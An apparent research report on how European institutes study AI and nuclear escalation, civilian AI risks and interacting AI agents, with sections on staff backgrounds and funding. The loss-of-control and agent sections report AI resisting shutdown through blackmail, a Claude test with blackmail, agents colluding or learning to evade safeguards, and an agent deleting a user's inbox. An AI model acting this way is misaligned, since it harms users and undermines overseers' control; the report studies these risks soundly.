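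In the first scenario, set in 2030, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel. China's software classifies the collision as deliberate and recommends sending drones and preparing missile defences. Taiwan's software classifies these moves as aggressive and activates coastal missile batteries. The two systems keep misinterpreting each other's actions, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so another country must have joined in, presumably the United States, but Johnson does not explain how.

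The second war begins with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The AI on an American warship mistakes Chinese reconnaissance drones for an attack and destroys several of them. China's software recommends a small nuclear strike as a warning, and the strike goes ahead before the people in charge fully understand the situation.

The early steps are believable, since software could easily mistake a reconnaissance flight for an attack. The last step assumes either that China has let software launch nuclear weapons, for which there is no public evidence, or that its leaders approve a launch almost without thinking, which would need more explanation than Johnson gives. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* describes a route to nuclear war that is more persuasive because it doesn't require any AI in the nuclear forces.

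Johnson defends fiction as a way to expose chains of failure that ordinary analysis misses. That is reasonable, but a story cannot show how likely such a chain is. Johnson also cites a Taiwan war game run by the Center for a New American Security in Washington, in which each side crossed red lines it did not know the other had. The game is somewhat better evidence because real players made the decisions, but it suggests that people can escalate by accident without AI.

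Johnson's remedies include thorough testing, joint exercises and a rule that several people must confirm any high-stakes military action. A government could adopt the confirmation rule alone, but confirmation would take time, and saving time is one of the main reasons armed forces want AI.

### How the EU consortium spreads the work

Much of this research passes through the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, in which SIPRI has a leading role. Sibylle Bauer, who directs SIPRI's studies on armament and disarmament, chairs the consortium, according to the consortium's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute* page. Chernavskikh helps coordinate SIPRI's consortium activities.

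The IISS team in Berlin makes the consortium's podcast. The consortium also publishes numbered papers, such as one by Tom Sauer in December 2024 on what new technologies and advanced conventional weapons could mean for nuclear deterrence. It holds seminars too, and Saltini wrote the 2025 brief for one of them.

The same specialists and papers therefore turn up repeatedly. Ellison and colleagues cite Sauer's paper and the IISS paper by Hoffmann and Alberque together to support the idea that conventional weapons might one day have effects comparable to nuclear ones. Johnson adapted the invasion scenario from a commentary for the European Leadership Network, which also got its French bibliography from Ifri, a Paris institute. This exchange helps a small field learn quickly, but it also makes agreement between the institutes weaker evidence than if each had reached its conclusions separately.

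### The institutes compared

The institutes used different methods, but none has been able to observe AI at work inside a nuclear command system.

| Institute | Question | Method | Main claim | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI, 2017–2020 | How could machine learning affect stability between nuclear-armed states? | Regional workshops and public documents | Fear of a rival's AI could cause a crisis before that AI exists | Keep machine learning out of the most critical nuclear systems until it can be tested; share more information |
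| SIPRI, 2024–2026 | How could AI outside nuclear forces lead to nuclear use, and what could governments agree? | Public documents, workshops and a comparison of existing rules | Conventional military AI could cause nuclear escalation by itself | A general promise of human control, followed by specific limits |
| European Leadership Network | How do the P5 see AI in nuclear command, and which uses are too risky? | Bibliographies, workshops and two exercises | Large models are riskier than older automation | A moratorium on high-risk models where failure would do most harm |
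| IISS | Would AI change strategy more than nuclear weapons did? (Payne) | An outside author's argument from history and psychology | AI could shift power quickly and favour the attacker | No institute proposal; Payne expected rules to lag behind the technology |
| Hague Centre | Could shared worries about new weapons support arms control between Europe and China? | Public documents and a survey of up to 25 experts | AI matters more for disrupting command than for a first strike | European limits on military AI, and continued talks with China |

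## Do these institutes study the risks of advanced civilian AI?

SIPRI studies these risks, though civilian AI is a small part of its AI research. It has published a report on the subject and an essay on AI agents, systems that plan and act without step-by-step human direction. It also runs a training programme with the United Nations. SIPRI's researchers discuss misaligned goals and loss of control, but mostly to describe a dispute between other experts. The European Leadership Network and IISS do not appear to have comparable work.

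### From weapons to ordinary software

SIPRI came to civilian AI through its work on weapons. In November 2020 it published a report on what universities and companies could do to make AI research more responsible, but the report was about risks from military uses. Most of its work on AI is still about armed forces. SIPRI's list of AI publications has 23 entries from May 2019 to February 2026, and judging by the titles, only one is mainly about the dangers of civilian AI in general: *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, by Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025).

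Ovink works for the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), SIPRI's partner in the training programme that produced the report. An article from the Indian think tank ORF, *AI risks for international peace and security*, describes the programme as a three-year, EU-funded project launched in early 2023. UNODA's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security* explains that the programme was created because people who develop civilian AI often do not know that others could misuse it for disinformation, cyberattacks, terrorism or war, and are unsure what they could do about it.

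The organisers held five workshops for graduate students, four roundtables with professors, six closed meetings with companies and seven broader dialogues. In July 2025 UNODA published their handbook, which includes exercises professors can use in technical classes.

Doctoral students told the organisers that it took a lot of imagination to see how theoretical research could do harm. The danger is clearer in applied work. For example, a researcher who posts an algorithm for controlling a drone swarm on a public website makes it available to armies and terrorists too. Boulanin and colleagues suggest options between full release and secrecy, such as describing an experiment without the details someone would need to repeat it. They do not report whether any participants later changed or withheld their work, so the programme's effect is unknown.

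### Three routes from civilian AI to conflict

The report divides the risks into misuse, accidents and structural effects. Misuse is the best documented. Just before Slovakia's 2023 election, an AI-generated recording circulated in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss how to rig the vote. The candidate lost to a Russia-friendly rival. Experts still debate whether the recording affected the result, and nobody has firmly established that Russia made it. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that criminals had used its model Claude to choose which data to steal and how much ransom to demand.

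Civilian AI can cause harm even if nobody uses it maliciously. If chatbots fill the internet with errors, people may stop trusting official information. If a cyberattack then paralysed much of the economy, a government might struggle to calm demands for action against a country that was not responsible.

Structural effects come from the progress of AI as a whole. Automation could cause unemployment and unrest, for example, and demand for minerals and water could cause local conflicts. Countries may also react to falling behind. The United States restricted exports of AI chips to China, and China's response included a UN resolution criticising such controls. SIPRI's 2020 study described a similar reaction to a rival's military AI.

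The definition is so broad that almost any harm from AI can count as a threat to peace. Many steps separate job losses from war, and the report gives little information about how likely each one is.

The researchers also surveyed a small group of experts about misuse. Fourteen of 15 gave political uses, such as deception and surveillance, the highest level of concern. Nine of 15 did so for cyberattacks, but only one of 14 for physical attacks. The survey did not cover accidents or structural effects, so it cannot show whether these experts worried more about fake recordings than about losing control of advanced AI.

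### Loss of control as a disputed risk

Boulanin and colleagues treat loss of control as a possible accident. In their main example, an AI system takes over critical infrastructure and blackmails officials to avoid being shut down. They acknowledge that such an event could cause global harm and that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton considers it increasingly plausible. But they class it as speculative and "highly contested", and report the complaint that focusing on it distracts from more urgent problems.

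They cite two main reasons for doubt. Some experts expected AI progress to slow for lack of data, computing power or better methods. Others thought society would take decades to adopt AI even if progress continued. The first objection looks weaker now, because AI has kept improving rapidly. The second applies more to job losses than to loss of control, because a system could escape from the laboratory that built it before it was widely used.

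The report doesn't settle the dispute, because it recommends "responsible innovation" for every risk. Under this approach, developers try to foresee harm, judge how likely and how serious it is, and change their designs accordingly. This makes sense for misuse, because testers can pose as criminals and see what the model will do for them. It is harder to find out how a highly capable system would behave if it had a real chance to escape human control.

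Even tests for misuse can miss a lot. When OpenAI prepared its early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 for release, its testers looked for malware and misleading political content but did not expect users to write spam for a dubious medical product. The researchers accept that testing methods are immature and that competing companies may neglect safety, so they want governments to set minimum standards together and fund independent testing.

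### How well-behaved agents could do harm together

A month before the report, SIPRI published *Before it's too late*, an essay by Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva. It warns of misalignment, as Saltini had, without calling the problem speculative. But its main argument is that agents could do harm together even if each one were aligned.

The argument starts from how AI agents work. A user sets a goal, and the agent plans and carries out the steps over a long period, using digital services, machines and other agents. Older autonomous systems followed known rules, but today's agents use language models, which are hard to inspect and may respond differently to the same input, so developers cannot predict everything an agent will do. It is even harder to predict what two agents will do together, because each reacts to the other and their developers may never have tested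 them together.

One of the essay's examples is a laboratory where agents run an experiment on dangerous pathogens. Suppose one agent moves the samples and another controls the ventilation. The first opens a cabinet for 30 seconds, which is safe while the fans are running. The second stops the fans for a routine check when, according to its information, the cabinet is closed. Each follows a sensible rule and would pass a safety test on its own. If the cabinet opens during the check, the pathogens could escape, even though neither agent had a bad goal or disobeyed an instruction.

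In another example, one country's agent tries to break into a network that another country's agent defends. The attacker learns that more aggressive methods get it further in, and the defender learns that active defence works better than passive defence. As both improve, the two countries could end up in an escalating cyber conflict. This example is less convincing as an interaction problem, because a defender that attacks foreign computers is dangerous by itself. Its owner could forbid such attacks, whereas in the laboratory example someone would have to examine how the two agents work together.

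The researchers also worry about emergence, in which a large group behaves in ways that none of its members would alone, as an ant colony does. Agents might learn together how to get around their individual safeguards. Hackers could also exploit the connections between agents, for instance by using one agent to spread a virus to others.

The best precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another helped cause a 15-minute fall in the American stock market that cost about $1 trillion. Those programs were far simpler than today's agents, but they show how quickly automated systems can push each other to extremes. The essay also cites an experiment in which groups of language models developed shared social conventions without central coordination. This is evidence that group behaviour can emerge, but not that it will be harmful. A third piece of evidence,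 a test in which Claude tried to blackmail company officials, involved a single agent, so it supports the worry about alignment instead.

The essay's October 2025 description of agents as limited to fairly simple tasks, such as booking flights and managing calendars, is already out of date. Agents can now often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, which makes the essay's call for early safeguards more pressing.

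### The safeguards SIPRI proposes

AI companies already train models to refuse harmful requests, use a second model to check an agent's planned actions, and monitor agents so that a person can step in. According to the essay, these measures mostly deal with a single agent or a single company's products, and no framework required companies to test their agents against each other's.

The three researchers want neutral test environments, known as sandboxes, where agents from different companies can interact safely. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, could help organise them, along with national AI safety institutes and an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The essay also proposes:

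- limits on which communication networks agents can use
- common protocols for messages between agents
- a unique identity for every agent
- "regulatory agents" that watch other agents
- a "social contract", meaning norms for how agents treat one another

In the laboratory example, a common protocol could require the ventilation agent to get confirmation that the cabinet was closed before stopping the fans. A sandbox test might reveal the need for this rule, but only if the cabinet happened to open during a check. Identities would mainly help investigators afterwards. Regulatory agents could respond quickly, but the researchers concede that these agents might collude with the ones they watch. The "social contract" is the least developed proposal, since the researchers do not say what the norms would be or who would enforce them.

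The simplest safeguard is to avoid using agents where a mistake could be disastrous. The researchers call large-scale deployment a choice and ask governments and companies to consider whether it is wise in areas such as defence and the life sciences. A laboratory could follow this advice without waiting for an international standard.

On 15 October 2025, Boulanin moderated an hour-long public SIPRI webinar on these ideas. SIPRI's notice for the event, *Governing the Peace and Security Risks of AI Agent Interactions*, lists three speakers: Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Sarah Shoker of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. The notice gives the topics but no conclusions, so it does not show whether the speakers agreed with the essay.

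### The deleted inbox

An incident from early 2026 tests part of the argument. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was using an agent called OpenClaw when it began deleting the messages in her inbox, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

The incident supports the essay's starting point that an agent may do something its user didn't intend, even when the user is an expert. It also shows the value of safeguards companies already use, since a second model could have checked the deletions or a monitor could have paused them. But only one agent was at fault, so the case doesn't show that agents that behave well alone can cause harm together. Neither a sandbox for rival companies' agents nor a common protocol would obviously have helped.

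Yue could end the problem by stopping one agent. But if other companies' agents had been waiting for replies to the deleted messages, and had cancelled orders or payments when none came, stopping OpenClaw would not have reversed those decisions. The essay similarly argues that problems are easier to contain with a few agents doing separate tasks than with many interacting systems.

### What the 2026 yearbook counts as a risk

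Boulanin's main publication on AI in 2026 is the SIPRI yearbook chapter *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). It reviews what governments did about AI in 2025, beginning with autonomous weapons and other military uses. The military risks it reports include less time for targeting decisions, malicious use, a widening technological gap between countries, and unintended escalation.

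The part on civilian AI covers UN talks, the AI summit in Paris and policy in the EU, China and the United States. Its clearest list of dangers comes from the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which asks developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

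The chapter uses "loss of control" in two senses without comparing them. In the EU code, it means people can no longer change or shut down a model. In the military discussions, it usually means people no longer make the decisions about using force. A weapon that chose its own targets but that people could still change or shut down would be a loss of control in the second sense but not the first. The chapter does not discuss how an AI system might come to have misaligned goals.

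Bruun and colleagues are similarly neutral about the Paris summit of February 2025, whose organisers moved the agenda away from catastrophic risks and towards the benefits of AI. They report that people who wanted commitments on advanced AI were disappointed, while those who preferred to discuss energy use and bias approved. The chapter is a policy review, so its choice of risks partly reflects what diplomats were discussing.

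The chapter does not develop the argument about interacting agents. Boulanin's other 2026 publication on SIPRI's list, written with Netta Goussac, is about how armed forces should buy AI. The list leaves out essays, so it may not include all of Boulanin's work on agents.

### The European Leadership Network and IISS

The European Leadership Network's most relevant work is on nuclear command. In it, Saltini discusses misalignment more directly than SIPRI's yearbook chapter does, but treats it as a reason to keep certain models out of nuclear systems. IISS has covered autonomous weapons, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the effect of AI on strategy. Neither the European Leadership Network nor IISS appears to have published a study of the dangers of civilian AI or of interactions between AI agents.

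## Who did the work, and where did they come from?

Eight researchers wrote or led most of the work on AI and nuclear weapons at SIPRI and the European Leadership Network. None of their public biographies lists a degree in computer science. Most came from nuclear policy or regional studies, while the people who run the institutes mostly came from government.

### The authors' backgrounds

Vincent Boulanin, who led SIPRI's first study, is a political scientist. According to the European Science-Media Hub's *Vincent Boulanin* profile, his doctoral dissertation was about how European arms companies expanded into the security business. He joined SIPRI in 2014 and finished the dissertation that October. In November, before the AI project began, he published a brief on cyber threats and nuclear dangers with Tanya Ogilvie-White.

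SIPRI's *Dr Vincent Boulanin* page also lists securitization theory, the study of how societies come to treat something as a threat, among his specialities. This may be one reason the 2020 report has so much on governments' fears of weapons that did not yet exist, although deterrence specialists have always cared about perceptions too.

His main co-authors knew Asia well. Lora Saalman was the first American to earn a doctorate from the international relations department at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and did all her coursework in Chinese. Her dissertation, also in Chinese, was on how changes in American and European export controls affected military modernisation in China and India, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's profile, *Lora Saalman*.

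Petr Topychkanov has a doctorate in history from Moscow State University, where he also taught courses on South Asia. He worked in the Carnegie Moscow Center's non-proliferation programme for 11 years, and the centre's page on him lists Urdu among his languages.

Fei Su studied Korean in China and public administration in Seoul, where she wrote a dissertation in Korean on whether the size of government affects corruption in China. SIPRI hired her in Beijing in 2015 as a research assistant. Her Korean probably helped the 2020 team search for evidence on North Korea.

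The table covers all eight researchers. The last column gives the most recent post in their public biographies.

| Researcher | Training | Earlier posts | Expertise | Latest post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent Boulanin | PhD in political science, Paris | None listed before SIPRI | Autonomous weapons, military AI, arms industry | Director of SIPRI's AI governance programme |
| Lora Saalman | PhD in international relations, Tsinghua; master's degree, Monterey | Carnegie–Tsinghua Center, Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, EastWest Institute | China's nuclear, cyber and advanced conventional weapons | Associate senior fellow at SIPRI |
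| Petr Topychkanov | PhD in history, Moscow | Carnegie Moscow Center | South Asia, nuclear arms control | Associate senior researcher at SIPRI; senior researcher at the Primakov Institute, Moscow |
| Fei Su | Master's degree in public administration, Seoul | None listed before SIPRI | Korean Peninsula, Chinese foreign policy | Senior researcher at SIPRI |
| Wilfred Wan | PhD in political science, California | Harvard, UN University, UN Institute for Disarmament Research | Reducing nuclear risk, verifying disarmament | Director of SIPRI's programme on weapons of mass destruction |
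| Vladislav Chernavskikh | Master's degrees in non-proliferation, Monterey and Moscow | Center for Energy and Security Studies, Moscow | Non-proliferation, US–Russian arms control | Researcher at SIPRI |
| Jules Palayer | Master's degrees in security studies, Granada and London | Junior lecturer at Leiden University | AI regulation, responsible innovation | Researcher at SIPRI |
| Alice Saltini | Master's degree in Russian studies and certificate in non-proliferation, Monterey | European Leadership Network, Institute for Security and Technology | AI in nuclear decisions | Senior research lead at the Rhode Island School of Design |

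Five of the eight (Saalman, Topychkanov, Wan, Chernavskikh and Saltini) had a background in nuclear policy. Four (Saalman, Topychkanov, Saltini and Su) had studied a region or its language in depth. Boulanin and Palayer came from broader security studies. None of the eight lists a degree in law or ethics. The biographies of Boulanin and Wan give only their doctorates, so either could have studied something technical as an undergraduate.

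SIPRI's specialists in law and ethics work mainly on non-nuclear military uses of AI. Laura Bruun studies how autonomous weapons affect compliance with the laws of war. Alexander Blanchard, a political theorist, came to SIPRI from the Alan Turing Institute in London, where he was the Dstl Digital Ethics Fellow. Dstl is the British defence ministry's research laboratory.

Saalman, Chernavskikh and Saltini all studied at the same graduate school in Monterey, California, now called the Middlebury Institute, and worked at its James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. They probably learned many of the same examples and arguments there, which is another reason to give agreement between the institutes less weight.

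This mix of training suited much of the work. Someone who has studied Chinese doctrine in Chinese is usually better placed than a computer scientist to judge how Beijing might react to American drones. The authors had less expertise to draw on when estimating how quickly machine learning would improve. The 2020 team did not foresee the rapid spread of general-purpose models, but it surprised many computer scientists too.

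### How they obtained technical knowledge

Boulanin and colleagues got much of the technical knowledge for their first study from the AI experts at their workshops and from contributors to the essay volumes, such as Shahar Avin and Martin Hagström.

Boulanin has also worked on projects with the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association, and co-wrote an article for its magazine in 2025. In 2024 SIPRI and the UN disarmament office released ten episodes of a podcast on responsible AI. Guests from Google DeepMind discussed its safety frameworks, and guests from the Frontier Model Forum discussed red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising large language models, was also a guest.

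Company researchers know their own systems better than outsiders do, but they have an interest in making their safeguards sound adequate. Inviting a critic helps balance that. But the podcast was about civilian AI, and a company that builds chatbots may not know how a missile-warning centre works.

Some technical knowledge came through junior staff. Vivianne Manlai, an intern, has one degree in engineering physics and another in philosophy, politics and economics, according to her SIPRI page. She joined SIPRI's AI governance programme through the Talos Fellowship, which places people in AI policy organisations. Her subjects included AI agents and tests of whether foundation models could help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

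SIPRI has more technical expertise on nuclear matters than on computing. The EU Non-proliferation and Disarmament Consortium lists 23 people at SIPRI with their specialities. Vitaly Fedchenko's specialities include nuclear forensics and reactors. Four people (Blanchard, Boulanin, Bruun and Palayer) list some form of AI, but nobody lists computer science. Diego Lopes da Silva, who co-wrote the 2025 essay on AI agents, mainly studies military spending.

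The European Leadership Network had a smaller team. The bibliographies it commissioned for Saltini's study added knowledge of particular countries, but probably little about how the models worked.

Relying on outside experts works well unless they disagree, because someone without technical training then has trouble deciding whom to believe. This may be partly why SIPRI's report on civilian AI left the dispute over loss of control unsettled.

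### Ministers, ambassadors and officials

Stefan Löfven has chaired SIPRI's governing board since June 2022, according to the institute's *Governing Board* page as of June 2026. He was prime minister of Sweden from 2014 to 2021 and earlier led IF Metall, a large trade union. LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety, also lists him among its people.

At least four of the other eight board members have served national governments. Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein was Jordan's ambassador to the United States, and Jessica Tuchman Mathews worked at the US State Department and on the White House's National Security Council staff. Jean-Marie Guéhenno was a French diplomat, and Mohamed Ibn Chambas was a Ghanaian politician and diplomat. No member's biography includes AI research. Brian Wong, a former vice president of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has the background closest to the AI industry.

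SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, spent more than 25 years as an Egyptian diplomat, over a decade of it in Washington. When SIPRI (2025) announced the appointment, it pointed to his work on arms control and his experience of running track-2 talks. He also taught at the US Defense Department's National Defense University. The UN secretary-general appointed him to an advisory board on disarmament in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Karim Haggag* page.

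Neither man was at SIPRI during its first study on AI and nuclear weapons. Haggag became director on 8 September 2025, after SIPRI had published three of its four papers on the subject from 2024 and 2025. Dan Smith was director throughout the earlier work, and Löfven credits him with widening SIPRI's research to cover emerging technologies.

The European Leadership Network has had similar leaders. Its co-founder, Des Browne, was Britain's defence secretary from 2006 to 2008, and the Charity Commission's *Trustees EUROPEAN LEADERSHIP NETWORK* page listed him as chair in March 2026. Adam Thomson, the network's director from November 2016 to December 2024, had been a British diplomat for 38 years. He was high commissioner to Pakistan and later ambassador to NATO, from 2014 to 2016, according to the network's *Adam Thomson* profile. Unlike SIPRI's current heads, he was in charge when his institute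 published its main study on AI, in 2023.

Jane Kinninmont, the European Leadership Network's director of policy, also served as acting director before leaving in June 2025 to run UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations. It is unclear who holds the top staff post now. Bekki Field became deputy executive director in September 2025. According to the network's *Bekki Field* page, she spent a decade in the British diplomatic service and then worked on pandemic preparedness in the health department.

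Bastian Giegerich has headed IISS since October 2023, according to Les Rencontres Économiques' *Dr Bastian GIEGERICH* profile. He worked in research and policy at the German defence ministry from 2010 to 2015 while also a consulting fellow at IISS. He then ran the team that produces *The Military Balance*.

None of the eight authors lists a post in a ministry or a diplomatic service. Saalman came closest, as an associate professor at the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, a US Defense Department institute. Several had worked for international organisations. Wan, for example, was at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, and Saalman had a one-year fellowship at the International Atomic Energy Agency, in the department that handles information technology for nuclear inspections.

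### Entering the field

The institutes look for leaders with experience of government or something close to it. In *A personal note from the Director of the ELN*, Thomson (2024) invited applications from Europeans who were security policy practitioners and could work in London or Berlin. He did not mention technical knowledge or research.

For junior posts, the authors' careers are a better guide. Most commonly, they started with a master's degree in non-proliferation or security studies, followed by an internship or a research assistant job. SIPRI's *Vladislav Chernavskikh* page gives one example. Chernavskikh took two master's degrees in non-proliferation, was an intern at the UN disarmament office and a research assistant in Monterey, then worked at a Moscow research centre. SIPRI hired him as a research assistant and later promoted him to researcher. Su also rose from research assistant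 to senior researcher.

The EU consortium is another route into this work. Kolja Brockmann, who works on arms export controls, came to SIPRI as a consortium intern in 2017 and later became a senior researcher.

Language skills clearly helped the older members of the group. Machine translation has since made Chinese and Korean documents much easier for anyone to read, so language skills alone are probably worth less to a newcomer than they were in 2017. They still help in closed workshops, where a participant may speak more freely in Chinese than in English.

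Palayer comes closest to having trained for this mixture of subjects from the start. SIPRI's *Jules Palayer* page lists a master's degree in science and international security from King's College London. A computer scientist who learned nuclear policy would offer something the authors lacked. However, the only sign here of SIPRI taking on someone with a technical degree for its AI work is Manlai's internship, which does not show that permanent jobs exist for such people.

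Saltini studied Russian and non-proliferation, then interned at the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban. She became a specialist in AI at the European Leadership Network. While there, she briefed foreign ministries, NATO and the EU's diplomatic service, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Alice Saltini* page.

By February 2025 Saltini was advising the US-based Institute for Security and Technology on AI and nuclear policy. The European Leadership Network's *Alice Saltini* page now lists her main post as senior research lead at the Rhode Island School of Design, an art and design college. She is also a research fellow at the University of Pisa and remains a non-resident expert at the James Martin Center.

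People with expertise in AI and nuclear weapons therefore seem to move easily between institutes, even to an unlikely one. It is less clear whether that expertise offers a secure job. Saltini moved several times in a few years, while Boulanin has been at SIPRI since 2014 and now runs a programme there. Staff pages also leave out people who took the same degrees and internships but never found a post.

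## Who paid for the work?

Governments provide most of SIPRI's income, and the Swedish government is by far the largest funder. But the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private American foundation, paid for SIPRI's first study of AI and nuclear weapons and for much of its recent work on escalation. The European Leadership Network received only about 30 per cent of its income from governments, according to its latest accounts, but the US government supported its main study of AI in nuclear command.

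Core grants and project grants give funders different kinds of leverage. A core grant pays an institute's general running costs, so the institute may depend on the funder even if the funder doesn't choose each topic. A project grant pays for a specific piece of research, so the funder and the institute agree on the question in advance.

### SIPRI's Swedish money

The Swedish Parliament gives SIPRI a core grant of SEK 28.4 million a year, or about $2.7 million at 2024 exchange rates. According to SIPRI's *Annual Report for 2023*, the grant covers rent, the governing board, part of the computer systems and the salaries of people who don't work on projects. It also leaves some money for research and fundraising. The amount has not changed since 2018, but other income has grown, so the grant's share of total income fell from 47 per cent that year to 25 per cent in 2023.

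The foreign ministry gives a second, "strategic" grant, which it has cut by more than half since 2022. Openaid, Sweden's public aid database, also describes this grant as core support in its entry *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) 2021-22*, so it makes sense to add the two together.

| Year | Core grant (SEK million) | Strategic grant (SEK million) | SIPRI's total income (SEK million) | Share from the two grants |
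|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 111.8 | 54% |
| 2023 | 28.4 | 20.0 | 112.9 | 43% |
| 2024 | 28.4 | 15.0 | 104.5 | 42% |
| 2025 | 28.4 | 14.0 | 112.6 | 38% |

The last row is less certain than the others. SIPRI's *Annual Review 2025* (2026) gives the core grant and the total but does not show the ministry's second grant separately. The SEK 14 million figure comes from the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Government to increase support to peace and security research* (2025), and the calculation assumes that SIPRI counted the full amount as income that year.

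The small drop in the Swedish share between 2023 and 2024 is also partly an accounting effect. In 2024 SIPRI began to treat work on its own databases as an asset, which added SEK 3.5 million to its stated income, although nobody paid it that money. If that amount is excluded, the Swedish share stayed at 43 per cent. The same correction raises the 2025 share to 39 per cent.

Other Swedish public bodies give SIPRI money too. In 2023, for example, the foreign ministry paid about SEK 3 million for a centre on climate and security. In total, the Swedish state provided 60 per cent of SIPRI's funding in 2022, 48 per cent in 2023 and 45 per cent in 2024, according to SIPRI's accounts.

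The ministry gave more direction on how to use the 2025 supplement than is normal for a core grant. It said the supplement would focus on disinformation in conflicts, migration and forced displacement, and climate and security, especially in regions of interest to Sweden. The list did not include nuclear weapons, and AI was relevant only through disinformation. SIPRI's nuclear researchers may still have benefited from shared services, but the ministry did not present the money as support for their work.

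The cuts hurt SIPRI's finances and staffing. The government did not set the 2023 strategic grant until 31 July of that year, which left SIPRI little time to find other money for salaries. SIPRI lost SEK 4.6 million in 2023 and SEK 6 million in 2024, and its reserves shrank from SEK 16.8 million to SEK 6.1 million. Its average staff fell from the equivalent of 87 full-time posts in 2022 to 76 in 2024.

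In response, SIPRI set up a unit to help researchers find outside grants. Researchers made 114 applications in 2024, up from 56 in 2022. Project income recovered in 2025, and the institute reported an operating profit of SEK 3.1 million. Most of that profit came from the new treatment of the databases, without which SIPRI would have roughly broken even.

SIPRI has suggested that relying less on a single large funder could be healthy in the long run. That is plausible, but the change also has drawbacks. Core funding lets an institute study questions that no funder has asked about, and researchers who have to write twice as many applications have less time for research.

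### Other NATO governments and the European Union

SIPRI's donor list for 2023 names six NATO countries. Germany gave SEK 6.5 million, including money from its state-owned development agency, and the Netherlands gave SEK 6 million. Britain gave SEK 4.6 million, Norway and the United States about SEK 2 million each, and France SEK 0.9 million. Together they gave SEK 22 million. The EU gave another SEK 9.3 million.

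Dividing these sums by SIPRI's income would exaggerate their share, because some grants cover several years or include money for subcontractors. For example, SIPRI's accounts record only SEK 6.3 million from the EU in 2023.

The accounts, which give a better estimate, record SEK 25.2 million from all foreign governments in 2023, or 22 per cent of SIPRI's income. NATO countries provided 78 per cent of the foreign government money on the donor list. If the same proportion applies to the accounts, NATO countries provided about 17 per cent of income that year, and the EU provided 6 per cent.

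Sweden, which founded SIPRI, joined NATO in March 2024. If the other members' share of SIPRI's income stayed the same, NATO governments, including Sweden's, provided about 62 per cent of it that year. SIPRI's funding sources had changed little, so the considerable rise in the NATO share came mainly from Sweden's membership.

Sweden, other governments and the EU together provided 83 per cent of SIPRI's income in 2022, 76 per cent in 2023 and 72 per cent in 2024. Private research foundations provided between 6 and 10 per cent. Most of the rest came from the UN, other international organisations and various smaller funders.

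Some of the governments are outside NATO. In 2023, Switzerland gave SEK 4.3 million, Japan and South Korea gave smaller sums, and the defence ministries of Australia and Taiwan also contributed. SIPRI's list for 2020 includes almost SEK 1.4 million from China's embassy. But neither China's government nor Russia's appears on the 2023 list, so the foreign government money that year came almost entirely from Western countries and their partners in Asia.

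### How the European Leadership Network and IISS are funded

The European Leadership Network is much smaller, with an income of £1.27 million in the year to February 2025 and 15 employees, according to the Charity Commission. Three government grants provided £386,096, or 30 per cent of its income.

The register does not name the three governments that gave the grants. They are probably Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom, whose foreign ministries are listed on the European Leadership Network's *Current Funders* page. All three countries are in NATO. The other funders on the page are private and include Carnegie, the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on reducing catastrophic risks.

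Carnegie's records list about $3.8 million in grants to the network between 2015 and 2023, the largest of them $1.17 million in 2023. Nearly all the money was for bringing Russian and Western specialists together or for discussions about the war in Ukraine. None of the stated purposes mentions AI, but the grants maintained the kind of contacts that a study of Russian and Western thinking needs.

The MacArthur Foundation, another American funder, gave the network $1.83 million in five grants between 2018 and 2022. Two of them, worth $1.5 million together, were for general operations. In 2019, before the network studied the P5's views on AI, a grant of $33,100 paid for an analysis of the P5's meetings and for recommendations to those governments.

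MacArthur then left the nuclear field, as it had announced in *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees*, and the network now lists it among past funders. Losing $1.5 million in general support over four years would matter to any organisation of this size, because project grants seldom cover all of an institute's running costs.

IISS has also had large government funders. In December 2016 the *Guardian* reported, citing leaked documents, that the institute had received £25 million from Bahrain's royal family. Defence companies also support IISS. Carnegie gave IISS $400,000 in 2024 through its peace and security programme, but Carnegie's list of grants does not state the purpose. IISS has no known report on AI in nuclear command, so this money cannot be traced to a particular study.

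### Grants for the AI studies

The table separates the grants for particular work from the general funding described above. Two of the projects are about military or civilian AI more broadly.

| Work | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| SIPRI's first study of AI and nuclear risk, 2017–2020 | Carnegie Corporation | $400,000 |
| SIPRI's work on conventional AI and nuclear escalation, from 2024 | Carnegie Corporation | $500,000 |
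| SIPRI's papers of March and October 2025 on governing AI in nuclear forces | German foreign ministry | Not itemised in SIPRI's accounts |
| SIPRI's work on how armed forces buy AI, 2025–2026 | Canadian defence department | C$50,000 |
| SIPRI's programme with the UN on responsible civilian AI | European Union | Not itemised in SIPRI's accounts |
| European Leadership Network's study of the P5, 2023 | US State Department | Not given by the network |
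| Firebreaks | Carnegie Corporation | Not given by the network |

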